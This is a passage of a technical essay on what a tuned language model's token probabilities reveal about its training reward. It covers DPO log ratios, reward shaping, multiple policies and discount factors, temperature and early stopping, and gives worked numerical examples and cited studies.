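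Suppose a prompt has N possible replies and M unfinished texts, counting the prompt itself. A token could then earn reward in N + M − 1 places. Behavior fixes the N − 1 differences in reward between whole replies and leaves M numbers free. M grows quickly with reply length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows up to 50,000 unfinished replies of one token and 2.5 billion of two.

The smallest interesting case has three replies. Let β = 1, and treat "Sure," as one token and each possible ending as another.

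| Reply | Reference probability | Tuned probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| "Sure, briefly" | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| "Sure, at length" | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Tuning raised the probability of beginning with "Sure," from 0.5 to 0.75. After "Sure,", it raised "briefly" from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowered "at length" from 0.5 to 0.2. The first column of the next table gives the log ratios of the four tokens. The second column moves 5 units of reward from the second token to the first, so "Sure," gains 5 and both continuations lose 5. The third column puts all the reward on the last token of each reply.

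| | Log ratio | 5 units moved to "Sure," | All reward on the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| "Sure," | 0.41 | 5.41 | 0 |
| "briefly" | 0.47 | −4.53 | 0.88 |
| "at length" | −0.92 | −5.92 | −0.51 |
| Total for "Sure, briefly" | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Total for "Sure, at length" | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.51 |

In the second column, the reward of 5.41 for "Sure," is mostly offset by the negative rewards that follow, which also affect the policy. The soft value after "Sure," is log(0.5 · e^−4.53 + 0.5 · e^−5.92) = −5, so the token is worth 5.41 − 5 = 0.41 in all, just as in the first column, and its tuned probability is 0.5 · e^0.41 = 0.75. The rewards for both continuations are lower than in the first column by the same amount, so their probabilities after "Sure," remain 0.8 and 0.2. No number of sampled replies could distinguish the two columns, and neither could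 the exact probabilities from both models.

Moving 5 units the other way would give "Sure," a reward of −4.59, well below that of "Sorry". The identified set therefore contains some rewards that favor "Sure," over "Sorry" and others that favor "Sorry". But in all of them the reward for "briefly" is 1.39 higher than for "at length", because both tokens end the reply and no later value can offset a difference in their rewards.

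These splits correspond to real choices in training. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, distinguish rewards for the whole outcome, for each step of reasoning and for each token. The standard recipe rewards the whole outcome and gives the entire score on the last token. If training reached its optimum, spreading the same totals over the steps would have produced the same model.

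Comparisons don't show how the reward is split among tokens either, because a labeler who prefers one whole reply to another doesn't say which word made the difference. According to Theorem 3.9 of Skalse and colleagues, even unlimited comparisons of complete sequences leave potential shaping undetermined.

### What a token's log ratio does measure

The log ratio of a token is still well defined once the reference policy and β are known. It equals Q − V, the advantage in reinforcement learning, and measures how much choosing the token improves the prospects for the total score compared with the soft value of the text so far. It is 0.41 for "Sure" in every column of the table. An auditor may say that this token improved the expected outcome relative to that soft value, but not that training rewarded the token.

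This distinction matters for an experiment on credit assignment, which means working out which parts of a reply are responsible for its score. Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and introduced two errors, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management position. The log ratios changed mainly at the incorrect words. Although the labelers had judged only whole summaries, the model had learned something about which details make a summary worse. This is a single example, which Rafailov and colleagues call qualitative. Even a perfect result would show only where the expected score fell, and a training reward given only at the end would produce the same pattern.

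A token-level formula can also make a reward model worse at judging new text. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) finds that rewards computed from a language model's probabilities depend more on superficial token-level cues than rewards from a model with a separate scoring output. In its analysis, when a model is trained on one reply, how the reward of another reply changes depends on how the individual tokens of both match the model's predictions. A low log ratio on a wrong salary may therefore reflect the error or the particular digits.

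The level of the log ratios is also easy to misread. Their average over the reference policy's own choices is −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative wherever the two policies differ. Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why, when developers first train a model on the preferred replies and then apply DPO, the implied reward of those replies falls during DPO and that of the rejected replies falls further. The preferred replies do become less likely, but this does not mean that the training reward has become lower for them, since DPO fits only the gap between preferred and rejected replies.

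Some uses of a reward do not depend on how it is split among tokens. One is a search that keeps several partial replies at a time and ranks them by the reward so far plus the value of what can still follow. Moving reward between tokens changes these two parts by opposite amounts, so their sum and the ranking stay the same. Rafailov and colleagues show that if the score includes the penalty toward the reference policy, this search is the same as searching for the most probable reply under the tuned policy. In their summarization test, keeping five partial replies raised the win rate against the preferred summaries by 10 to 15 percent. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which they regard as a sign of over-optimizing an imperfect reward.

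### Is there a reward in a pretrained model's logits?

A model's logits are the raw scores that it turns into token probabilities. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that they already contain a reward in any model trained to predict the next token, before any preference tuning. One method of inverse reinforcement learning looks for the function Q that makes a set of demonstrations most probable. Predicting the next token maximizes the same quantity, so the logits solve the method's problem and can serve as Q. Subtracting the soft value of the next state then leaves what Li, Xu and colleagues call the endogenous reward:

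r(s, a) = α · log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

Here α plays the role of β. The mathematics is correct, but it selects one reward from a large set consistent with the same predictions. The formula comes from the theorem of Cao and colleagues, with a uniform reference policy and v computed from the raw logits. The model's predictions don't determine this v. Suppose one model gives two possible tokens the logits 2 and 0, and another gives them 7 and 5. Both models assign probabilities of 88 and 12 percent and have the same training loss, but at α = 1 the soft value of the state is 2.13 in the first and 7.13 in the second. In the second model, the endogenous reward of the token that led to this state is therefore 5 lower, and the rewards of the tokens that follow are 5 higher. This is the same transfer as in the "Sure," example. In a real network, the logits in different states come from shared weights,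 so they can't shift independently, but their level still depends on how the network was built and initialized as well as on the text.

Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward can't be recovered even with full knowledge of the policy. They therefore prove their guarantees for comparisons between whole replies, where the intermediate values cancel. The total reward of a reply is then α times its log probability, plus a constant that depends on the prompt. This removes the arbitrary level of the logits, but it still requires the strong assumption that the people who wrote the training text chose nearly optimally for a single reward, with no habits of their own that a reference policy would have to account for. Under that assumption, frequent text counts as good by definition.

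This can go wrong when, for example, a model answers a question correctly 60 percent of the time, spread evenly over ten phrasings, and gives the same wrong reply word for word the other 40 percent. At α = 1, each correct reply then scores 1.9 lower than the wrong one, although the model is right more often than wrong.

The experiments test log probability as a score for whole replies. On RM-Bench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two replies, the endogenous reward averaged 70.2 percent accuracy, compared with 70.1 percent for the best of four models trained specifically as reward models. It did far better than all four on chat but worse than the best of them on mathematics and code. However, it came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developer had already tuned to follow instructions, so the result is weak evidence about what pretraining alone provides. The test also cannot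 support a claim about rewards for single tokens, because each reply's score was a sum over all its tokens, and any other choice of v that is zero at the end would have given exactly the same accuracy.

In another experiment, Li, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own endogenous reward, and its average on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8 percent. The model was already optimal for this reward, but only under an objective that includes a bonus for randomness with weight α. The new training used a different objective, with a small KL penalty of 0.01, so it could still change the model. At α = 1, the exact optimum of the new objective would be each reply's original probability raised to the 101st power and then rescaled. This kind of training concentrates the model on the replies that were already most likely, which can help in mathematics but requires no information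 beyond the original probabilities.

Later work corrects for biases that arise when log probability is used as the reward. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) starts from the plain log probability and reports a bias toward trivial text, which it corrects by comparing the model with a second, more general one. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, study models trained on example replies and note that log probabilities favor short replies, since every additional token lowers the sum. They subtract the log probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through the same training. This subtraction changes the total reward of a whole reply, whereas dropping the value terms only moves reward between tokens. So although *Generalist Reward Models* and *Beyond Imitation* start from nearly the same theorem, they can rank the same two replies differently because they compare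 the model with different references.

The split over tokens is only a convention unless something besides the token probabilities determines it. A training objective that depends on the level of the logits could do this. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a term to the usual prediction objective that ties the value of each state to that of the next. Shifting all the logits in one state then changes the loss, so training selects a particular v. But this choice depends on the added term, and the selected v may not match anyone's reward.

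Another possibility is to use outside evidence. In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) assume that pretrained logits act as Q but find that the resulting signal reflects likelihood more than sound reasoning. They sample several solutions to a problem, keep those that pass a final check, and use them to build a potential. The value computed from the raw logits cancels out of the combined reward, so the check supplies what the method adds to the model's own predictions.

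A more direct test would compute V from the raw logits after many partial solutions and check whether adding V to the token probabilities improves predictions of which solutions end well. If it did, and if separately trained models agreed, the level of the logits would carry information about future success. The comparisons of whole replies in *Generalist Reward Models* cannot show this because V cancels out.

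### Conversations and tools

In a conversation, the model's last token does not determine the next state, because the user may answer a question, ignore it or leave. If the model calls a calculator, the same input always gives the same result, so the output can be treated as more text and the analysis of single replies still applies. A web search may return different pages for the same query on different days, in which case the query does not determine the next state, just as with a user.

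The log ratio of an action now contains the average value over the possible responses, but the conversation continues from only one of them. The intermediate values no longer cancel exactly. Summing over the model's own tokens in a conversation that began with prompt x gives, without discounting,

Σ β · log(π / π_ref) = total reward − V(x) + Σ (expected V(s′) − actual V(s′))

The last sum measures luck, and is negative when users responded better than expected and positive when they responded worse. An observer could find the difference in reward between two replies to the same prompt by subtracting one log ratio from the other. For two conversations, the same subtraction also includes the difference in luck, which the observer cannot compute without knowing V.

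Changing v changes the expected total reward of every strategy for conducting the conversation by the same amount, v(x), because luck averages out to zero. Behavior therefore still determines how much better one strategy is than another on average across all users, provided that the observer knows how those users respond. It does not determine how much better one particular conversation was than another.

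Suppose a model either answers a vague request at once or asks a clarifying question, and tuning raised the probability of asking from 0.5 to 0.6. At β = 1, the log ratio is 0.18 for asking and −0.22 for answering at once. After the question, 80 percent of users supply the missing details and 20 percent leave, and nothing further happens.

| Reward if the user gives details | Reward if the user leaves | Average for asking |
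|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2.68 | −9.82 | 0.18 |

The reward in the first row doesn't depend on whether users leave. The reward in the second row gives a large penalty for losing a user, but users leave rarely enough that asking is still worthwhile. The two rewards differ by S′-redistribution and lead to the same policy. They would lead to different behavior if more users started to leave, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reward.

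The labelers' comparisons could have distinguished these rows, because someone who compares complete conversations sees how each ended and can prefer those in which the user stayed. Under Theorem 3.9 of Skalse and colleagues, such comparisons leave the reward ambiguous up to potential shaping, but not up to redistribution among next states that can occur. For single replies, an optimal tuned policy preserves everything that comparisons between replies to the same prompt reveal about the reward, but for conversations, the policy can lose information about the users' responses that the comparisons contain.

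Rafailov and colleagues suggest extending DPO to conversations and to agents that browse the web, but their derivation relies on each token leading to a single next state, with no randomness. If developers used the same loss on conversations with unpredictable users, it would equate the total reward with the sum of log ratios and omit the luck term. The fitted policy could then reflect differences that came from the users as if the model's words had caused them.

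The observer has to know the transition probabilities, which are hard to obtain. Cao and colleagues suggest estimating them by counting how often each next state follows a given state and action. Counting works for engines because many engines pass through the same mileage. A long conversation almost never occurs twice, so the observer needs a model of how users behave. Any error in that model carries over into the recovered reward.

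The observer also has to know whether training counted later rewards. Developers often score each reply on its own, given the conversation so far. In that case γ is effectively zero between turns, and a higher probability of asking questions means that the training reward favored the questions themselves. If the developers scored whole conversations instead, the reward may have come only from the better answers that the questions made possible. Cao and colleagues remark that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume that the chooser considers only immediate reward. An observer can't tell from one tuned model which assumption is right, but Cao and colleagues prove that two policies trained on the same reward with different discounting, or with sufficiently different transitions, would identify that reward up to a constant.

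## Observations and assumptions that narrow the set of rewards

An analyst who observes only one policy cannot distinguish an action's immediate reward from the value of what it makes possible later. Observing a second policy, trained on the same reward under different conditions, sometimes makes this possible. Without a second policy, the analyst may still arrive at a single reward function by making an assumption about the reward or adopting a convention.

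### A second environment or discount factor

Suppose two owners face the same engine costs, but one gives next month's costs much more weight. Where their decisions differ, the difference must come from the future, since the immediate rewards are the same. Cao and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. Their formula for the reward contains an unknown soft value function for each owner, v₁ and v₂. Both formulas describe the same reward, so setting them equal removes it. If the two owners also share a reference policy and β, what remains is

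β · log(π₁(a | s) / π₂(a | s)) = γ₁ · Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) · v₁(s′) − v₁(s) − γ₂ · Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) · v₂(s′) + v₂(s)

The observer knows everything here except the two value functions. With n states and k actions, there are n · k linear equations in 2n unknowns.

The solution can never be fully unique, because adding one constant to every reward changes no behavior. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if this is the only freedom left. Formally, whenever two functions w₁ and w₂ satisfy

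w₁(s) − γ₁ · Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) · w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ · Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) · w₂(s′)

for every state and action, at least one of them must be constant. Under this condition, Theorem 2 leaves two possibilities: either no reward fits both policies, or the reward that fits is unique up to a constant. So a second policy adds evidence and, unlike a single policy, can refute the claim that one reward explains the behavior.

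A two-state engine shows how the calculation works and how it can go wrong. Keeping the engine always leads to high mileage, and replacing it always leads to low mileage. Let β = 1, with a uniform reference policy. Apart from an overall constant, one policy leaves a single number open, namely the reward for replacing a high-mileage engine minus the reward for replacing a low-mileage one. Call it c. For each owner, let d be the log-odds of keeping a low-mileage engine, and let l be the log probability of replacing at low mileage minus the log probability of replacing at high mileage. Then

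c = (d₁ − d₂ − γ₁ · l₁ + γ₂ · l₂) / (γ₁ − γ₂)

If the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, an error of 0.01 in the numerator changes c by 0.025. If they are 0.9 and 0.89, the same error changes c by 1, which could easily exceed c itself. The theorem covers both cases, but the second answer is useless unless the probabilities are almost exact. Cao and colleagues generalize this with singular values, which measure how strongly a linear system responds to changes in different directions. The smallest singular value is always zero because of the free constant, and the system is badly conditioned when the second smallest is tiny compared with the largest.

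The assumptions in this example can also be checked. If the difference between the owners' log-odds of keeping the engine is not the same at low mileage as at high mileage, either the owners have different rewards or the model of their behavior is wrong.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the value-distinguishing condition with an equivalent one that a computer can check. They collect the coefficients of the equations in a matrix with 2n columns, where n is the number of states. Two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank of this matrix, the number of independent columns, is 2n − 1. For three policies, the required rank is 3n − 1. In all 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was 35, the value required for two policies.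 In a grid of 100 squares, they recovered the reward from two policies that differed only in how often a move went in an unintended direction, and again from two that differed only in their discount factors.

A small error in the estimated transition probabilities can make dependent columns look independent, which raises the estimated matrix's rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the second-smallest singular value of that matrix to exceed a threshold proportional to the estimation error.

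They also prove that in some problems no number of observed policies is enough to identify the reward. This can happen when part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the decision maker does. A bonus for sunny days then changes no decision, so behavior cannot reveal it. In their windy version of the grid, the reward stayed ambiguous however many policies they observed, and policies beyond the fourth did not reduce the ambiguity.

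### Restrictions on the reward

An analyst with only one policy can instead restrict what the reward may depend on. Cao and colleagues study rewards that depend on the state but not the action. Many policies fit no such reward, so behavior can refute the restriction. When a policy does fit and transitions are deterministic, the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either in one step, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. Rolland and colleagues note that the rank condition behind this result is also the condition for two discount factors to suffice to identify the reward.

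For text, however, this restriction rules out no behavior and only selects one way of splitting the reward over tokens. If the reward depends only on the text so far, ending the reply and adding another token earn the same immediate reward. At the optimum without discounting, β times the gap between their log ratios is then the soft value of the longer text. An observer can repeat this calculation for every unfinished reply and obtain a state-only reward for any tuned policy. The restriction also leaves the prompt constant undetermined, because no token leads to the prompt.

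Two models tuned on the same token rewards but with different discount factors would provide evidence about the split. The end-of-reply token shows how much their soft values differ at each unfinished text. The token that leads to that text gives a second equation for the same two values, so the two equations determine both. Only the prompt lacks the second equation. But developers usually train language models without discounting, so few such pairs will exist.

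Assuming that the reward stays constant over time helps identify it when a process has a deadline. An owner who will scrap a vehicle next month has less reason to think ahead than one who will keep it for five years, so one owner's decisions at different times work like policies with different horizons. Cao and colleagues prove that this can identify the reward up to a constant when the observer knows the final reward. The result also requires every state to be reachable in the same number of steps. Text doesn't meet this requirement because a ten-token unfinished reply can occur only after ten tokens.

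A stronger restriction is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies independently of that choice. With 400 states, two policies gave a matrix of rank 552, far short of the 799 needed. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital after depreciation, and investment, the rank rose to 803. That was enough to determine both value functions and all three weights, with no constant left undetermined.

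The same assumption would determine the prompt constants of a language model. Suppose the training reward is a weight w times the length of the reply, with the same w for every prompt. If a 200-token reply scores 0.5 more than a 100-token reply to the same prompt, w is 0.005 per token, which gives the reward of every reply to every prompt. We can check part of this against behavior, because a 300-token reply to that prompt must score 0.5 more than the 200-token reply. We cannot check from behavior whether two 200-token replies to different prompts earn the same reward, so that claim rests entirely on the assumption.

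### Normalizations and measured averages

Setting the reward of an anchor action to zero in every state is a convention and adds no evidence. van der Laan and colleagues generalize the anchor. They choose a reference rule ν for selecting actions and fix the average reward under it in each state:

Σ ν(a | s) · r(s, a) = g(s)

One way to narrow the set of rewards is to require that, in each state s, the average reward under a chosen policy ν equals a known value g(s). If ν always selects one action, that action is an anchor whose reward is fixed at g(s). If ν is uniform and g is zero, the rewards in each state sum to zero. For sequential choices, the normalized reward can be computed from the observed policy π by first treating log π(a | s) − g(s) as if it were the reward and finding q(s, a), the long-run value of taking action a and following ν afterward. The normalized reward is then g(s)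 plus q(s, a) minus the average of q(s, ·) under ν.

For whole replies, the calculation just subtracts an average. Developers who shift a reward model's scores to average zero over the reference policy's replies are doing this calculation with ν equal to the reference policy and g equal to zero. In the three-reply example at β = 1, this shift changes the implied rewards of A, B and C from −0.34, 0 and 1.10 to −0.21, 0.13 and 1.22, and keeps the gaps between them the same.

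The same equation can be based on evidence if someone has measured g. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest estimating g from auxiliary data that includes the rewards of actions drawn from ν. For a language model, the training reward model's score for one reply to a prompt would be enough to fix that prompt's constant. To fix every token's reward, the observer would also need such a measurement for each unfinished text.

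An analyst can identify differences in long-run value between policies, such as strategies for conducting a conversation, without a convention or a measurement to narrow the set of rewards. Van der Laan and colleagues show that using the logarithm of the observed policy in place of the reward gives the correct differences, provided that the policies being compared face the same transitions and discount factor as the observed one.

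For language models, the log ratio takes the place of the logarithm. In the three-reply example, the average implied reward is 0.16 over the tuned policy's replies and −0.13 over the reference policy's. If the tuned policy is optimal for the training reward, tuning therefore raised the expected reward on this prompt by 0.29, whatever the value of the prompt constant. The gain calculated this way equals β times the sum of the forward and reverse KL divergences, so it is positive for any two models that differ, even if neither was tuned on a reward.

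### Combining sources of data

Skalse and colleagues show in Theorem 4.1 that if each of two data sources can distinguish some rewards that the other cannot, combining them leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone. They warn that most sources have similar ambiguities when the environment stays the same, so they point to data from several environments.

Combining observations can help when a tuned model's β is unknown. Without β, the observer has only the relative sizes of the reward gaps. Suppose the observer also learns that labelers chose C over A 67 percent of the time. On its own, this rate fixes the gap between C and A at ln(0.67 / 0.33) ≈ 0.71 but gives no information about B. The log ratios of C and A differ by 1.44, so β is about 0.71 / 1.44 ≈ 0.5, and the observer can then calculate every other gap. This assumes that the labelers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model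 and that the training reward reproduces those choices exactly.

### Two models with different penalties

Developers often tune several models on the same reward with different values of β to find a good setting. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, show how the optimal policies are related. If one model used β and another β / λ, then

π_β/λ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · (π_β(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))^λ

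Taking logarithms shows that the gaps in log-ratio between replies to the same prompt are λ times as large in the second model. Here are the three replies with β halved, so λ = 2.

| Reply | Reference probability | Tuned, β = 1 | Tuned, β = 0.5 | Log ratio, β = 1 | Log ratio, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.245 | −0.34 | −1.05 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.137 | 0 | −0.38 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.618 | 1.10 | 1.82 |

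The gap between A and B doubles from 0.34 to 0.67, and the gap between B and C from 1.10 to 2.20.

Liu and colleagues use the relation to imitate a model with another β without retraining, but it can also be used to test the assumptions behind it. If the gaps between replies in one model are not proportional to those in the other, or if the factor changes from prompt to prompt, some assumption has failed. The models may have had different rewards, one may have stopped short of its optimum, or the penalty may have had another form. Under a forward KL penalty, for example, halving β for a model with the probabilities in the β = 1 column would multiply the gap between A and B by 1.3 and the gap between B and C by 2.0.

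The test applies to complete replies, not to single tokens. In the earlier example with "Sure,", halving β would raise the probability of that first token from 0.75 to 0.924. Doubling the token's own log-ratio gap would raise it only to 0.9, because the value of what follows also depends on β. Liu and colleagues mix the two models token by token, so they describe their method as an approximation. They report that the mixed models behaved very similarly to retrained ones. This gives the theory some support, but similar overall behavior is weaker evidence than proportional gaps for every reply would be.

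Passing the test leaves the scale of the reward undetermined. Doubling the reward and both values of β would produce the same two models, so the observer learns only the ratio of the two β values. If the reference policy is known, the second model does not narrow the set of rewards either, because its probabilities follow from λ and the first model's probabilities.

When the reference policy is unknown, however, an observer who knows λ can use the second model to recover it. With λ = 2, squaring each of the first model's probabilities and dividing by the second model's probability for the same reply gives values proportional to the reference policy. For the three replies these are 1.02, 0.29 and 0.146, which rescale to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. An observer who doesn't know λ can still rank the replies to a prompt by reward if they know which model had the weaker penalty. The higher the ratio of a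 reply's probability in that model to its probability in the other, the higher its reward. The earlier result that behavior reveals nothing about the reward without the reference policy therefore holds for one tuned model but not for two. Once the second model has been used to recover the reference policy, testing the theory requires a model tuned with a third value of β.

### Two models with different references

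A similar test compares models that started from different reference policies. In *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) prove a lemma for reusing solutions to earlier tasks. It shows that replacing the reference policy π₀ with π₁ leaves the optimal policy the same if the reward also gains β · log(π₀ / π₁). If the reward stays the same instead, the tuned policy has to change by a predictable amount.

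Suppose two models are trained with the same reward and β but different references, and each model's log ratios are computed against its own reference. At the optimum, the difference in log ratio between any two replies to the same prompt must be equal in both models. An observer can check this without knowing β. In the three-reply example, training from a uniform reference would have given A, B and C tuned probabilities of 0.15, 0.21 and 0.64 instead of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The ratio of tuned to reference probability differs between the two models, but by the same factor for all three replies. If the models had different values of β, the differences in log ratio would have to be proportional instead of equal.

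Again, passing this test adds no constraint on the reward when the references are known. The test can also miss an error that both references share. Suppose the observer uses two published models as references, but before preference tuning the developers trained each of them further on the same polite dialogues, which raised the odds of polite replies by the same factor in both. The log ratios would still match, and the recovered reward would wrongly include a preference for politeness. Comparing models tuned with different values of β would expose this error, because the reward's contribution to the log ratio grows as β shrinks, while the mistaken part stays the same.

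### What would fix a prompt constant

In ordinary preference tuning, prompts come from a data set, and the model has no influence over which one it gets. The prompt is therefore like the weather in the theorem of Rolland and colleagues, which the agent cannot influence either. A constant added to the reward of every response to a given prompt cannot be determined from behavior, whatever the reference model or the value of β, so collecting more tuned models does not help identify it.

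A prompt constant can affect behavior only if an earlier choice influences which prompt comes next. Suppose a model in training first picks one of two questions and then answers it. The reference policy picks each question half the time, and the tuned model picks the first 73 percent of the time. At β = 1, the log-odds have moved by ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1, so the first question's soft value is about 1 higher than the second's. Adding each question's soft value to the implied rewards of its replies puts the rewards for both questions on one scale, leaving a single unknown constant. This works only if picking a question earned no reward of its own and training credited the choice with the answer's reward. If the model met such choices only after training, the formula would not apply, because its picks would show how it generalizes.

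Conversations contain choices of this kind, because a reply affects what the user writes next. But the reply usually earns its own reward too, and a second group of users can help separate that reward from the reward for what follows. In the earlier clarifying-question example, two rewards fitted the model's behavior, one with no penalty for users leaving and one with a heavy penalty. If developers tuned a second model on the same reward, but with half of the users leaving instead of 20 percent, it would ask the question 60 percent of the time under the first reward and 3 percent under the second.

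Labelers could also supply the missing comparison by judging which of two exchanges went better when the exchanges began with different prompts. By Theorem 3.9 of Skalse and colleagues, comparisons between complete sequences that begin in different states leave only one constant undetermined, and it is the same for all starting states. Such judgments would therefore help to fix the constants in the training reward, which the usual comparisons between two replies to the same prompt cannot do. However, a model tuned on one prompt at a time would behave the same whether or not these constants had been fixed.

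## Errors when the policy is not the optimum it is assumed to be

The inversion assumes that the observed policy is the exact optimum of a known objective. If it isn't, the formula still returns an implied reward that fits the policy perfectly, but that reward includes whatever else shaped the probabilities. Some departures from the optimum only stretch or shrink the reward gaps between replies, while others reverse the order of the replies, and an observer with a single tuned model may have no way to detect the reversal.

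### Sampling temperature

An observer can infer the wrong reward even from a model that reached its optimum if the service running it changes the probabilities before sampling. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Temperatures below 1 make likely tokens even more likely. Suppose each of the three replies in the earlier example is a single token, and a service samples the tuned model at temperature 0.5, which squares the probabilities before rescaling. The last column shows what an observer would get by counting replies and applying the inversion at β = 1.

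| Reply | Reference probability | Tuned probability | Sampled at T = 0.5 | Reward from tuned probabilities | Reward from samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.66 | −0.34 | −0.06 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0 | −0.64 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 1.10 | 0.86 |

A and B have swapped places. For single-token replies, the computed gap between y₁ and y₂ is

(1/T) · (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) + β · (1/T − 1) · log(π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂))

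The first term only rescales the true gap. The second is a bonus for replies the reference policy already favored. Here this bonus outweighs the true gap because the reference policy gave reply A 3.5 times as often as reply B.

An observer who knows T can undo the change by raising each token's observed probability to the power T and rescaling, which turns 0.66, 0.11 and 0.24 back into 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. An observer who doesn't know T cannot even rank A and B, because B ranks higher if the assumed temperature is below about 0.68 and A ranks higher if it is above that.

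Sampling the reference model at the same temperature gets around this problem for single tokens, where it multiplies every reward gap by 1/T. It can fail for longer replies because the service sharpens each token's distribution separately. In the earlier example with "Sure,", the reference policy splits evenly at both steps, so temperature leaves it unchanged. At T = 0.25, the tuned model gives "Sorry" 1.2 percent of the time and "Sure, at length" 0.4 percent. The computed rewards are −3.7 for "Sorry" and −4.2 for "Sure, at length", which reverses the order of the true rewards, −0.69 and −0.51.

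### Stopping before the optimum

Developers stop training after a limited number of updates. If every log ratio had by then covered the same fraction of the distance to its final value, the observer would recover the right order with gaps that are too small, as if β had been larger. Gradient training does not generally move all replies at the same rate, however. Suppose a policy has one adjustable logit per reply and starts at the reference policy. The first update on the penalized objective changes each logit in proportion to

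π_ref(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

At the first update, the KL penalty has no effect because the policy still equals the reference. Rare replies move slowly because the policy seldom produces them. With reference probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for A, B and C and rewards of 1, −1 and 2, the average reward is 0.7 and the changes are proportional to 0.21, −0.34 and 0.13. After this update, A has a higher implied reward than C, although C's training reward is twice A's. Further training would correct the order. At the optimum for β = 1, A is back at about 0.70, and C has risen to 0.27. In a real network, replies share weights, so how fast each one moves depends on more than its frequency, but an unfinished run is still not guaranteed to rank them correctly.

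DPO can also produce gaps that are too large. If labelers judge each pair only once, the data show which response won but not how close the decision was. A larger implied gap always fits such a label better, so the loss has no finite optimum if the policy is flexible enough to fit every pair separately. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* cites a 2024 analysis by Fisch and colleagues in which DPO's implied rewards overfit and tend toward infinite size. DPO can then assign similar gaps to a pair on which labelers would have split 60 to 40 and a pair on which nearly all would have agreed, and the size of those gaps depends largely on how long training ran.

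### When the network cannot represent the optimum

Training may also reach the best policy a network can express and still fall short of the formula's optimum. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case with three replies, here called D, E and F, with rewards of 12, 12 and 0. The reference policy is uniform and β = 1, so the unrestricted optimum divides almost all the probability equally between D and E. But the policy has only one adjustable number, x, between −4 and 4, and gives D, E and F probabilities proportional to e^(x/2), e^(−x/2) and 1. Any change in x that raises D's probability relative to F's therefore lowers E's relative to F's by the same factor.

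| Reply | Training reward | Probability after DPO | Implied reward | Probability after reinforcement learning | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 12 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| E | 12 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.02 | −3.04 |
| F | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.12 | −1.04 |

Reinforcement learning on the correct reward moves x to one end of its range, such as x = 4. F's share is 33 percent at x = 0 and 12 percent at x = 4, and this drop raises the penalized objective from 8 to 9.9. The other end gives the same objective, with D and E exchanged. DPO stays at x = 0 because the comparisons of D with F push x up, those of E with F push it down equally strongly, and the ties between D and E keep it at zero.

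Both methods have found their exact optimum within the same restricted class, but neither policy reveals the reward. An observer of the first model would conclude that tuning had rewarded nothing. An observer of the second would infer that D's reward is 4 units higher than E's, although the two are equal, and would rank the worthless F above E.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that under a similar restriction, DPO's result also depends on how often labelers compared each pair. In one experiment, a policy that started out uniform over three replies ended with probabilities of 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, which were in the wrong order, and its average reward fell. With ten comparisons of each pair, it ended with 0.21, 0.48 and 0.31, and its average reward rose. The implied rewards of the first two replies switched order, although their true rewards had not changed.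 When a policy cannot fit every reward gap, DPO gives more weight to the pairs with the most comparisons, and the finished model contains no record of those counts.

Large language models are far more flexible than a policy with one parameter, but Shi and colleagues give a reason why capacity can still matter. A reward model only has to score complete replies. A policy chooses token by token, so it also has to encode the soft value of every unfinished reply, which depends on the reference policy as much as on the reward. They tested this on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using a separate harmlessness model as the true reward. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers, reinforcement learning on the true reward did better than an online form of DPO, which compares replies from the model in training. When they limited the reward model instead and left the policy free, online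 DPO did better. These experiments measured how well the policies performed, and an observer's errors about the reward could be larger or smaller than the differences in performance.

### When DPO and reward-model training agree

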